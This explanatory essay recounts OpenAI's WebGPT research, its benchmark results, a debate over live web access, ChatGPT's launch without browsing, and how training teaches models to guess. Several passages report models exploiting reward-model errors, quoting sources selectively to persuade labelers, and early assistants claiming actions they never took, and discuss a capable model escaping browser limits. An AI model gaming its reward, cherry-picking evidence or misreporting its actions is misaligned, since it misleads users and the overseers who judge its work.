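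For example, the best version of WebGPT answered a question, picked at random by the researchers, about why people consider certain words "bad". It wrote that no single explanation covers all such words, since their histories differ and their meanings vary between cultures and families. It cited a Vermont Public Radio passage that makes the same points in similar language. A labeler can see the match without training in linguistics, and two labelers are likely to agree. The answer's opening remark, that everyone learns not to use certain words in public, has no citation but passes as common knowledge. WebGPT had collected five passages from three websites and cited two of them.

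When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it gave the same reasons for requiring citations. It said citations make the labeler's task more manageable and less ambiguous, which reduces errors in the training data. Wikipedia loosely inspired the method, according to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*.

A claim can be false even when its cited source supports it. One human demonstrator, answering the same question about bad words, cited a Dictionary.com page and copied its claim that a racist insult dates back "hundreds of centuries". That would be at least 20,000 years, so the page's author presumably meant hundreds of years. A labeler who only compared the claim with its reference would have accepted it.

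The labelers' trustworthiness ratings offer some protection against bad pages, but they depend on a decision about what makes a source reliable. Nakano and colleagues say this required difficult judgment calls, and they do not expect everyone to agree with their choices. They also doubt that WebGPT learned much of the nuance in those choices.

Labelers also see only the passages the model chose, which may be one-sided. To counter this, Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, but they did not test it on WebGPT.

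### Turning preferences into a score

Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the demonstrations (behavior cloning). To make the reward model, they copied the behavior-cloned model and replaced its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a question and an answer with references as input. They trained it on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for testing.

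The exact formula for the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and the function on the right is the sigmoid. A difference of 1 gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. (This matches the agreement rate between labelers by coincidence.) Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

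During training, the reward model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the labeler's choice. If it scored A one point above B and the labeler chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards and eventually past each other. For a tie, the target is 50%, which pulls the scores together.

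### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The researchers used the reward model in two ways, the first of which was reinforcement learning. Each episode included both browsing and writing, and the reward model scored the answer at the end. Training could therefore reward an early search that led to a good answer. Nine in ten of the questions came from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA. The limit on browsing actions varied at random between 20 and 100.

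The answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps. The researchers therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after each episode, which roughly halved the number of episodes needed for training.

Training penalized the model 0.02 points for each unit of difference between its word probabilities and those of the behavior-cloned version, added up over the episode. The researchers stopped training the largest model when the difference reached about 12 units, a penalty of only about a quarter of a point. Stopping early probably did as much as the penalty to keep the model from drifting into answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

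Best-of-64 used the behavior-cloned model as it was, with up to 6,400 browsing actions for a single question.

Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain behavior-cloned model 68% of the time. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 58%. Turning these percentages back into reward scores with the sigmoid gives a gain of about 0.75 points for best-of-64 and 0.32 for reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the gap:

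- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what they yielded with hindsight.
- The reward model learned mostly from answers by behavior-cloned and best-of-n models, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings that need tuning, and best-of-n has almost none.

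They did not test these explanations separately. The comparison is also uneven, because best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computing on every question, while reinforcement learning needs extra computing only during training. For a service that can make only one attempt per question, the 58% result is more relevant.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little improvement over best-of-n alone. Both methods optimize for the same reward model's score, so they exploit the same mistakes in it. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, which makes choosing among 64 of them less useful.

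The gap between behavior cloning and reinforcement learning was originally larger. The researchers closed much of it by tuning the behavior-cloned model more carefully, especially how long it trained and how randomly it chose words. A carelessly tuned baseline would have made reinforcement learning look considerably better than it was.

### What more data and larger models added

For their experiments on scale, Nakano and colleagues scored answers with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, because asking people to compare every version of the model would have been slow and expensive. Scores from the first reward model would have exaggerated the improvement from best-of-n, which selects the answers that the first model scores highest, including some that it overrates.

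Measuring best-of-n this way would normally take n fresh answers for every estimate. The researchers found a cheaper method that reuses the same answers. They sampled N answers to a question and sorted them from lowest to highest by the first reward model's score. The expected result of best-of-n is then

$$\sum_{k=n}^{N} w_k V_k, \qquad \text{where } w_k = \binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

V_k is the second reward model's score for the answer in position k. The weight w_k is the share of all possible groups of n answers in which that answer ranks highest. It ranks highest when the other n − 1 answers in the group all come from the k − 1 answers below it.

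Suppose n = 2 and there are four answers, listed from lowest to highest score under the first reward model. The second reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the first model would select the fourth answer in three, the third in two and the second in one, so the expected score under the second model is (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0.6. The answer that the first model scores highest is only second-best under the second model. For the largest model, these estimates matched people's preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected them to become too optimistic for much larger n.

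They then measured what happened when they doubled the data or the size of the models:

| What doubled | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Answers scored 0.13 points higher |
| Parameters of the answering model | Answers scored about 0.09 points higher |
| Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points |
| Parameters of the reward model | Reward model's accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points |

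A gain of 0.13 points is small. The sigmoid of 0.13 is about 0.53, so people would prefer the model trained on twice as many demonstrations about 53% of the time. A gain of 0.09 points corresponds to a preference of about 52%. Doubling the full set of demonstrations again would have taken another 1,550 hours of work.

Matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 with demonstrations alone would take nearly six doublings, to about 350,000 demonstrations, if the trend held that far beyond the data. Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters is nearly eight doublings, which at 0.09 points each adds about 0.7 points. Best-of-64 therefore improved the largest model about as much as a 230-fold increase in size, although the trend for model size was noisy.

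A fixed amount of computation can run a small model many times or a larger one fewer times. Nakano and colleagues found that some best-of-n sampling was usually worthwhile, but that beyond a point it was better to use a larger model. Their main tests used 4 attempts with the smallest model, 16 with the middle one and 64 with the largest, without reinforcement learning.

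## What browsing added to GPT-3, and where WebGPT still failed

People slightly preferred WebGPT's answers to ELI5 questions, the kind it was trained on, over those of the demonstrators who had taught it to browse. Nakano and colleagues also tested it on questions about popular misconceptions and on quiz questions. Only the quiz test compares GPT-3's answers with and without browsing with most other things kept equal.

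### Open-ended questions from Reddit

Nakano and colleagues first tested WebGPT on ELI5 questions that they had not used in training. Labelers compared answers from the best version of the model (175 billion parameters, best of 64 attempts) with answers that demonstrators had written using the same browser. Both sets of answers included references, and the labelers followed the same procedure as for the training comparisons. They preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and rated the two sets about equally accurate.

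A model that only imitates people would not normally have its answers preferred to theirs more than half the time. Nakano and colleagues therefore attribute WebGPT's result to human feedback, which in this version means the reward model that picked the best of 64 answers. They acknowledge that an imitating model could also win by making fewer random errors than the people it imitates.

The sigmoid formula gives a rough estimate of how much the selection mattered. The best-of-64 model's 56% preference rate against the demonstrators corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points, and it led the plain behavior-cloned model by about 0.75. If these scores can be subtracted, the plain model trailed the demonstrators by about half a point and would have won only about 37% of comparisons with them.

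The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and labelers preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, and that citations would reveal which answer came from the model. So they removed citations and references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed criteria. These contractors followed a short set of instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more helpful to the questioner. The best model in an earlier study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer had won only 23% of comparisons with Reddit answers, though it used much less computing.

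The win over Reddit is larger, but Nakano and colleagues trust the comparison with the demonstrators more, for several reasons:

- Without references, labelers have difficulty judging accuracy. Even with a search engine, they often need expertise.
- Short instructions leave it unclear which criteria a labeler applied.
- WebGPT's style differs from that of Reddit users, so removing the citations did not fully disguise it. It writes much more like the demonstrators.
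- Some Reddit answers contained links, which the labelers had orders not to open. This may have counted against those answers.
- People go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, which the instructions did not ask labelers to reward. Many questions there also attract only a few low-effort answers.

Under the short instructions, WebGPT also got no credit for being up to date, which is one of the main advantages of browsing. Because many of the Reddit answers were old, labelers had to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. For a question about the current US president, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all counted as correct.

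Neither test included GPT-3 without a browser, so the 56% and 69% figures cannot show how much browsing contributed. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly, because labelers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. They cite earlier research in which retrieval reduced hallucination in conversation, and WebGPT's accuracy ratings, which matched the demonstrators'. But if labelers miss subtle errors, they can give two sets of answers the same rating even though one contains more of these errors.

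### Questions about common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, had helped create it. Graders score each answer on whether it is true and whether it is informative. These goals can conflict, since "I have no comment" counts as true but is not informative.

The dataset mainly tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model's training encourages. If people often write that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, a model trained to predict their text should learn to write it too. More data or computing would not fix this, because the training rewards repeating the superstition. Non-imitative falsehoods occur when a model fails at its training objective, and they include most hallucinations. If a model invents a birthday, for example, the real one would have been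 a better prediction.

Of the answers from the best version of WebGPT, 75% were true and 54% were both true and informative. The 21% that were true but uninformative were partly a result of how the test was run. WebGPT normally writes a paragraph, so the researchers cut its answers to 50 tokens and then deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This accidentally left 74 answers across the test, about 3%, empty, and they counted as true but uninformative. The cut may also have removed the useful part of other answers.

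GPT-3 answered the same questions with two prompts from TruthfulQA, the "QA prompt" and the "helpful prompt". With the helpful prompt, the largest GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. Every WebGPT model gave a higher share of true answers than any GPT-3 model with either prompt.

Fewer than 75% of GPT-3's answers were true. That share includes refusals, which counted as true and made up 49% of its answers with the helpful prompt. Fewer than 26% of its answers can therefore have been both true and informative, less than half of WebGPT's 54%. More than 25% of GPT-3's answers were false, so it was wrong on about half or more of the 51% of questions it attempted. WebGPT attempted almost every question and was wrong a quarter of the time.

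Larger WebGPT models also gave more answers that were both true and informative, while larger GPT-3 models did not, with either prompt. This fits the idea of imitative falsehoods, because a larger model answering from memory may reproduce popular beliefs more faithfully. People still did better than WebGPT.

Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's advantage to its tendency to use reliable sources. Bing filters out some bad pages, and the researchers told demonstrators and labelers to value trustworthy references. This is plausible, but WebGPT, unlike GPT-3, had also learned from thousands of human answers and a reward model, and TruthfulQA cannot separate the effect of the browser from that of this training. Also, people graded WebGPT's answers, while a program graded GPT-3's. The program's scores closely match human judgments for GPT-3, but it was not designed for answers in WebGPT's style.

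### Quiz questions with and without the browser

The most direct test of browsing against memory uses TriviaQA, whose questions call for a name or a few words. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a copy of GPT-3 to extract a short answer from WebGPT's long one. They trained another copy in the same way but without WebGPT's output, so it had to answer from its own weights. This kind of comparison is called an ablation, because it removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

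Training for this step used only 256 quiz questions. WebGPT itself was the behavior-cloned model, which made one attempt at each question without using the reward model. The researchers blocked trivia websites because WebGPT might have found the questions and their answers there.

On TriviaQA's development set, GPT-3 answered 58.7% of questions correctly from memory and 69.5% with WebGPT's output. Browsing therefore added 10.8 points and cut GPT-3's errors by about a quarter, from 41.3% of the questions to 30.5%. These scores are not comparable with the 71.2% that GPT-3 reached in 2020, which was on the official Wikipedia test questions.

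The researchers also divided the questions by their overlap with TriviaQA's training set, the questions published for training models. Some questions also appear in the training set, perhaps in different words. Others share only an answer with a training question. The rest have neither kind of overlap.

| Overlap with TriviaQA's training set | GPT-3 from memory | GPT-3 with WebGPT's output | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
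|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.7% | 69.5% | 10.8 | 26% |
| Same question | 75.9% | 86.3% | 10.4 | 43% |
| Same answer only | 61.6% | 73.2% | 11.6 | 30% |
| No overlap | 39.0% | 52.4% | 13.4 | 22% |

The last two columns run in opposite directions. On questions with no overlap, GPT-3 was wrong 61.0% of the time, and browsing corrected 13.4 points of that, or 22%. On repeated questions it was wrong only 24.1% of the time, and browsing corrected 10.4 points, or 43%. A user who asks 100 questions of each kind would get about three more additional correct answers from browsing on the unfamiliar ones. But when GPT-3 did not know an answer, WebGPT was about twice as likely to make up for it if the question was a repeated one. (These are net figures, since browsing may also have turned some correct answers into wrong ones.)

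One possible explanation, which the test did not check, is that facts that are easy to remember are also easy to look up. Quiz writers repeatedly ask about famous people and events, and the web has many pages about them. A question that appears only once may be about something obscure, which GPT-3 is less likely to have learned and Bing is less likely to put at the top of its results.

Overlap is also an imperfect sign of what GPT-3 had memorized. It is measured against TriviaQA's training set, and GPT-3 saw only a few hundred of those questions in this experiment. GPT-3's knowledge came mostly from web text and books, so a question with no overlap may concern a fact it had read thousands of times. Still, GPT-3 did 37 points better on repeated questions than on those with no overlap, so the two groups clearly differ in how hard they are to answer from memory, though overlap itself may not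 be the reason. Kandpal and colleagues measure familiarity more directly by counting the relevant documents in a model's own training data.

Another weakness of the comparison is that one copy of GPT-3 received WebGPT's whole written answer to work from, while the other received only the question. Later models recall more when they can write text before they answer, so part of the 10.8-point gain might come from the extra writing. A fairer control would have let GPT-3 write its own paragraph without browsing. WebGPT had also learned from 143 demonstrations on TriviaQA questions. These differences probably don't account for the whole gain, since a web page can supply facts that GPT-3 never learned.

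UnitedQA, a specialized system that fetches passages from the documents supplied with TriviaQA, scored 68.9% in one version and 70.5% in another, the second slightly above WebGPT. The first version did better than WebGPT on repeated questions (89.3% to 86.3%) but worse on those with no overlap (44.3% to 52.4%). Nakano and colleagues suspect this is because UnitedQA had trained on many more TriviaQA questions. WebGPT used far more computing and could search the live web, but it had learned mainly to write explanations, so matching a specialized system on trivia questions was a good result.

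### Unreliable pages and faulty paraphrase

Nakano and colleagues picked two TruthfulQA questions to show WebGPT at its best and worst. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with the QA prompt predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry if you did it on purpose. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, GPT-3 answered that it had no comment with either prompt, which counted as true. WebGPT said that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

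In the second case, browsing made the answer worse. GPT-3 declined to answer, while WebGPT searched for support and found it on an unreliable page. Nakano and colleagues suggest that training on ELI5 had not prepared WebGPT for questions like these. A Reddit question about how magnets work is likely to lead the model to ordinary science pages, but a search about wishes can lead it to pages that promote magical thinking. The team proposes training on questions chosen to provoke such mistakes, with close attention to how labelers rate the trustworthiness of sources.

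Even when its sources were sound, WebGPT made paraphrasing mistakes. These are harder to notice than outright fabrications because most of the sentence matches the source. To catch them, a reader has to compare the wording closely, which the labelers found difficult.

### Questions that assume a false belief

WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Nakano and colleagues tested this in a small experiment on three sizes of WebGPT, using ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a skeptical question, a neutral one, and one that took the false belief for granted. The moon landing questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. That makes 60 questions, although the paper lists 63 questions on 21 topics.

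The researchers then checked the central and specific claims in each answer. They marked an answer inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims were not easy to verify. At all three model sizes, questions that assumed the false belief tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical questions did. Nakano and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence. Each model gave about 20 answers per type of question, so chance alone could easily shift one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

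The WebGPT paper also recorded whether each answer explicitly affirmed or rejected the false belief. All three models rejected it more often than they affirmed it, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The question's wording had no clear effect on this tendency.

The two results are compatible. A model asked how often the Illuminati meet under Denver airport can avoid affirming that they exist and still fill its answer with claims that nobody can verify. It can also call the story a myth and get the details wrong. So WebGPT did not simply agree with whatever the user believed, but a user with a false belief may have received worse information than one who asked neutrally.

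Some assumptions come from the model instead of the user. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from the plain behavior-cloned model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American". Only four focused on another named culture (two Croatian, one Vietnamese and one Indian). Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included at least one typically Western detail. When asked specifically about a Vietnamese wedding, the model usually described one, so it could find the information but seldom looked for it unprompted.

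The reward model did not correct for this. The highest-scoring of the 64 answers, which best-of-64 would have returned, included a note that there is no standard or typical *American* wedding. Nakano and colleagues list GPT-3's training text, the search results, the contractors and the research team itself as possible causes of the bias. Browsing gives a model access to pages about weddings around the world, but the model still writes the query and chooses which results to open.

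### References that persuade

Labelers saw only the passages that WebGPT had selected, so its training could reward one-sided quotation. This can happen without anyone programming it or the model intending it, because training strengthens whatever selection of passages labelers like.

One question from the experiment, "How are sunflowers able to track the sun across the sky?", shows how this could happen. The researchers list it as a misconception. A search in those words will bring up pages that explain the supposed mechanism, and a model that quotes one of them can write an answer with a reference for every claim. A labeler who doesn't know botany would see good support for each claim and might never learn that the premise was in doubt.

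Nakano and colleagues regard WebGPT's acceptance of such premises as an early sign of cherry-picking. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more subjective. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it predicted that people would eventually need more than cited sources to judge a model's accuracy. The evidence from WebGPT is thin, though, because the stance experiment was small and the model may have accepted premises because it searched with the user's own words, not because it had learned to persuade.

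References can also make people trust an answer more than they should. People tend to rely too heavily on automated systems, a habit called automation bias, and Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's. This makes each false answer more harmful, even if false answers are rarer. WebGPT's claim about the power of thought, for example, comes with a quotation from a real web page, whereas GPT-3 gives no source for its claim about seven years of bad luck.

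The same citations let a careful user catch mistakes that would be hard to spot in GPT-3's answers. They can open the cited page, see what kind of site it is, and read the text around the quotation. A developer can also inspect every search and click that led there. The benefit depends on how many users check, which the WebGPT experiments did not measure.

### The dispute over live web access

AI safety researchers argued in 2021 and 2022 about WebGPT's access to the live web during training. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk very low. They accepted that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around the browser's limits, but thought WebGPT was far from capable enough. For stronger models, they suggested a higher burden of proof, and they also proposed tripwire tests, which tempt a model to misbehave to see whether it does. OpenAI acknowledged that even sending queries and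 following links can have side effects, and said it was working on internal safeguards.

Critics on online forums objected to this reasoning. Some held that keeping an AI system off the internet is the most basic precaution a developer can take. Others pointed out that following a link on a badly built site can delete a file or ban a user, even though under web standards a request to view a page should not change anything.

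The critic who objected in most detail conceded that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but worried about where the research might lead. Reinforcement learning on the live web rewards a model for acting effectively where many actions are irreversible and hard to supervise. The critic argued that if OpenAI did this with a weak model, others would copy it with stronger ones, and the practice would be hard to stop once it became dangerous.

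Hilton had replied to concerns of this kind in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, arguing that as AI systems improve, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm. Only very strict isolation would then make much difference, and Hilton thought it would hamper research so much that it would be hard to justify. Hilton also saw an advantage in facing the risks early, while the stakes are low and developers can practice assessing them. However, Hilton urged careful thought before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

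The critic thought the first argument supported the opposite conclusion. If even a little access lets a capable model do great harm, that seems a reason to accept the drawbacks of isolation. Partial restrictions might also help, for example by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. The two sides were closer on the second argument. The critic agreed that early experiments can expose problems, but wanted much stronger safeguards and a clear statement that such research should soon stop.

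A defender of the project replied that the main danger comes from making models more intelligent, and that web access adds little to it. The defender considered a weaker model with a browser safer than an equally useful stronger model without one, and argued that a model clever enough to do serious damage online could probably also do it offline by influencing its users. The defender also expected that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat its reward model, researchers would learn a great deal from it with almost no harm done.

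Much of this disagreement is about whether isolation can still protect people once a model is both capable and badly motivated. WebGPT was too weak to provide evidence on that, but its results are relevant to the narrower complaint about reinforcement learning. The best version of WebGPT did not use reinforcement learning, and adding it to best-of-64 improved answers little, so OpenAI could have skipped the part of the training that most worried the critic with very little loss in answer quality. Best-of-64 also rewards successful browsing, but it only selects among finished answers and does not change the model's weights.

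The two sides also disagreed about whether WebGPT would speed up AI development. The critic expected browsing to make language models far more profitable and so attract investment. The defender thought most acceleration comes from larger models and successful products. But the defender accepted that an impressive demonstration might draw people into the field, and considered this the best argument against publishing. Another participant noted that Facebook's AI researchers had connected a language model to a search engine about six months earlier. That system only added search results to the conversation and could not click links or move around a page.

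Nakano and colleagues did not specify how much proof of safety a stronger model would need. The project's defender offered a rough threshold for taking the direct risk seriously, saying the case for WebGPT would have looked very different if it had accounted for more than 0.1% of the total risk from OpenAI's activities.

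## Why the first ChatGPT was released without browsing

OpenAI developed the assistant that became ChatGPT with a browser attached, then released it without one. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman, who led the project, said the team had de-emphasized browsing because the model's internal knowledge "was so good".

### From WebGPT to a chat assistant

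WebGPT took one question and returned one answer. Schulman told Patel that question answering should happen in a chat, because people want to ask follow-up questions and a model sometimes needs to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. After the first version, it was clear to the team that the next one should be conversational.

The team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. GPT-3.5 was good at both language and code, and the team soon became excited about using it to help programmers. They worked on the assistant for most of the year. Browsing was one of its features, but Schulman did not consider it the most interesting one.

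OpenAI's main effort at the time was a separate line of instruction-following models. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, staff first tuned it using the methods from that line. The tuned model was occasionally amazing, but it was unreliable and hallucinated a lot. Schulman recalled that people forgot about chat for a while. The chat team kept working and eventually mixed the instruction data with its own conversations. Schulman found the chat models easier to use and better at recognizing their own limitations. He thought this was partly because contractors had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas "complete this text in a helpful way" was an unclear task for both them and the model.

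The team then tested the assistant with friends and family. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, published two years after the release, reports that the group had about 50 people and that roughly 10% of them used it every day. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview.

Schulman's recollection is the only source for the stated reason for playing down browsing. He was in a good position to know, but he was speaking 18 months after the launch. He did not say when the team removed browsing altogether, or whether the friends and family had it. There appears to be no published comparison of the assistant with and without browsing. The closest is WebGPT's quiz test, in which browsing added 10.8 points, but it used the older GPT-3.

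Schulman's remark is also ambiguous. He may have meant that the assistant answered factual questions about as well without the web, or equally that people got more out of its help with code and writing, where looking things up matters less. The second reading does not depend on the assistant being as accurate without the web, and it fits his comment that browsing was not the interesting part.

### Timing, GPT-4 and competitors

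Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others shelved ChatGPT in the fall of 2022 to work on products for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that nobody there had thought the chatbot was really useful.

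Four OpenAI employees gave The Verge similar accounts. The team had considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping the assistant general. They also disagreed about when to launch. One reason to wait was that they could build ChatGPT on GPT-4, a better model already in development with web browsing and a tool for running code. Some staff wanted something more polished, especially after Facebook had to take down Galactica, a language model for science, for generating false research. Others worried that competitors would release their chatbots first, according to New York Times reporting that The Verge cites. Schulman and Altman wanted to release the technology quickly, and Schulman cast the deciding vote.

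He made the final decision with two weeks left in November. Much of the system already existed, but nobody had tested its security, so the team spent most of those two weeks trying to make it misbehave. A live browser would have given them more to test. A year earlier, Nakano and colleagues had also called for a higher burden of proof before stronger models got web access. None of these accounts says that either consideration influenced the decision or mentions the cost of running searches for a free service.

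OpenAI's staff also expected few users. In an account that Willison quotes, the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and many employees didn't notice the launch. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. A team that expects a small audience for an early demonstration has little reason to delay it for a missing feature, especially one already planned for the next model. This is an inference from the timing, but it explains the lack of browsing at least as well as the quality of GPT-3.5's stored knowledge does, and both explanations could be true.

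### What a model should know and what it should look up

In the fall of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL that he still expected retrieval, with citations to trusted sources, to be a big part of any solution to language models' plausible-sounding nonsense.

The host asked where to draw the line between what a model should know and what it should look up. Schulman rejected both a tiny model that knows only language and a huge one that knows everything. He found it hard to separate factual knowledge from understanding. People get by without memorizing most facts because they can look them up, but someone who works in a field benefits from knowing many facts, because they can recall them quickly and combine them.

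On this view, a model with good internal knowledge is better at many things besides reciting facts, so it made sense for OpenAI to improve that knowledge first. But this is no reason to leave search out permanently.

The host also asked whether models can tell when they don't know something. Schulman answered "sort of". A model handles questions at the core of its knowledge well, and OpenAI had trained its instruction-following models to recognize that they lack information about current events. Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge are harder, but he was optimistic about those too, because a language model's next-token predictions are generally well calibrated. He thought a model therefore has the information it needs to judge whole answers as well, and he didn't see it as an insurmountable problem to get a model to express its uncertainty about as well as a person does.

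### How copying answers teaches a model to guess

Schulman argued in a public lecture on April 19, 2023, that training might reduce hallucination without browsing if a model has a usable signal of what knowledge it has stored. The lecture is available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

He compared a model's parametric knowledge to a network of linked facts, according to a summary by The Decoder. Training on a small set of questions and answers mostly teaches the model how to use that network. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", which the model already has stored, the model learns to answer from its stored knowledge. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, *Solo*, was not in the model's original training data. The answer is correct, but training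 on it rewards the model for confidently producing a title it has no basis for, and the model may do the same with other films that were not in its training data.

Conversely, if a contractor writes "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold knowledge. Choosing better contractors does not help, because the right example depends on what this model has stored, which the contractor can't see.

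Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions, and contractors write correct answers to all 100 for its training. If the model learns only to always answer, it will answer all of the next 100 questions and make up about 30 of the answers. Now suppose the contractors can't answer 40 of the questions and write "I don't know" for those instead. If the model could have answered 25 of the 40 correctly, this trains it to withhold correct answers.

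Leo Gao had made a more general form of the argument in December 2021 in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that copies someone with more knowledge than it has must fill the gaps with guesses and act on them as confidently as that person would, with no sign that it is guessing. Gao's example of a calculator that carries a small penalty for use applies equally well to a browser. People use the calculator when a sum is too hard for them. A model that copies their decisions will use it too often if it is better at arithmetic than they are, and too rarely if it is worse.

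Gao noted that a developer could in theory avoid the problem by giving the model all the information the human has, but considered this impractical in general. For factual questions, retrieval can supply much of that information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Yoav Goldberg distinguishes questions about a supplied text from questions a model must answer from memory, and sees a danger of learned guessing only in the second kind. WebGPT's demonstrators wrote their answers from quoted passages that the model could also see, so imitating those answers mainly taught it to use passages. When OpenAI dropped the browser, the assistant had to answer from memory, which increased the risk of learned guessing.

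### Rewarding "I don't know"

Schulman proposed that developers first train the model on examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits a mistake, so that it learns how to do these things. Imitating these examples cannot teach the model *when* to do them, so developers then use reinforcement learning.

Goldberg describes the kind of reward this needs: high for a right answer, fairly low for "I don't know", and strongly negative for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

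$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times k$$

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 75%. The table applies this to three questions, with invented probabilities.

| Question | Chance of being right | Expected points if wrong answers cost nothing | Expected points if wrong answers cost 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
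|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre of *Star Wars* | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 | Answer |
| Name of the Han Solo film | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| Birthday of a little-known researcher | 1% | 0.01 | −2.96 | "I don't know" |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing on any of the questions, including the birthday, scores better on average than saying "I don't know." With the penalty, a model that answers all three questions loses 2.6 points on average, while one that answers only the first gains 0.96.

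The model doesn't have to output a probability for this to work. During training it sometimes answers and sometimes declines, and whichever gets more reward on a given kind of question becomes more likely. But the network must contain something that distinguishes the questions it can answer from the rest, which is why Schulman's point about calibration matters. The model must also occasionally output "I don't know" from the start, or training has no such responses to reward. Goldberg therefore recommends beginning with some examples for the model to imitate.

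A larger penalty for wrong answers prevents more of them, but it also makes the model withhold more right answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. On 100 questions where its chance is 85%, it would then avoid 15 wrong answers but give up 85 right ones.

The assistant can learn some of its limitations with much less training than this. Schulman told Patel that early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, and this generalized to abilities the examples didn't cover. These limitations are easier to teach because every contractor knows that the assistant can't send email, whereas nobody knows in advance which birthdays it has memorized.

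### Evidence for and against learned guessing

Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's own results contradicted it. One cited the paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model for following instructions that the company calls a sibling of ChatGPT. This reader noted that versions trained only to copy human answers hallucinated less than both the original model and versions trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters.

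Neither result tests Schulman's claim very well. The InstructGPT researchers counted invented information in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should come from a supplied text. Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory.

Another reader suggested that training which adjusts all of a model's weights would teach it that the film is called *Solo*. That may be true, but Goldberg had already considered it. Memorizing one answer is harmless but not very useful, because developers want the training to carry over to questions it didn't include. The model may then apply a habit of answering to those questions even when it doesn't know the answer.

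*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In controlled experiments, a model's made-up answers tended to resemble the answers in training examples that went beyond its knowledge. Changing those training answers, for instance to "I don't know", changed how the model responded to other unfamiliar questions.

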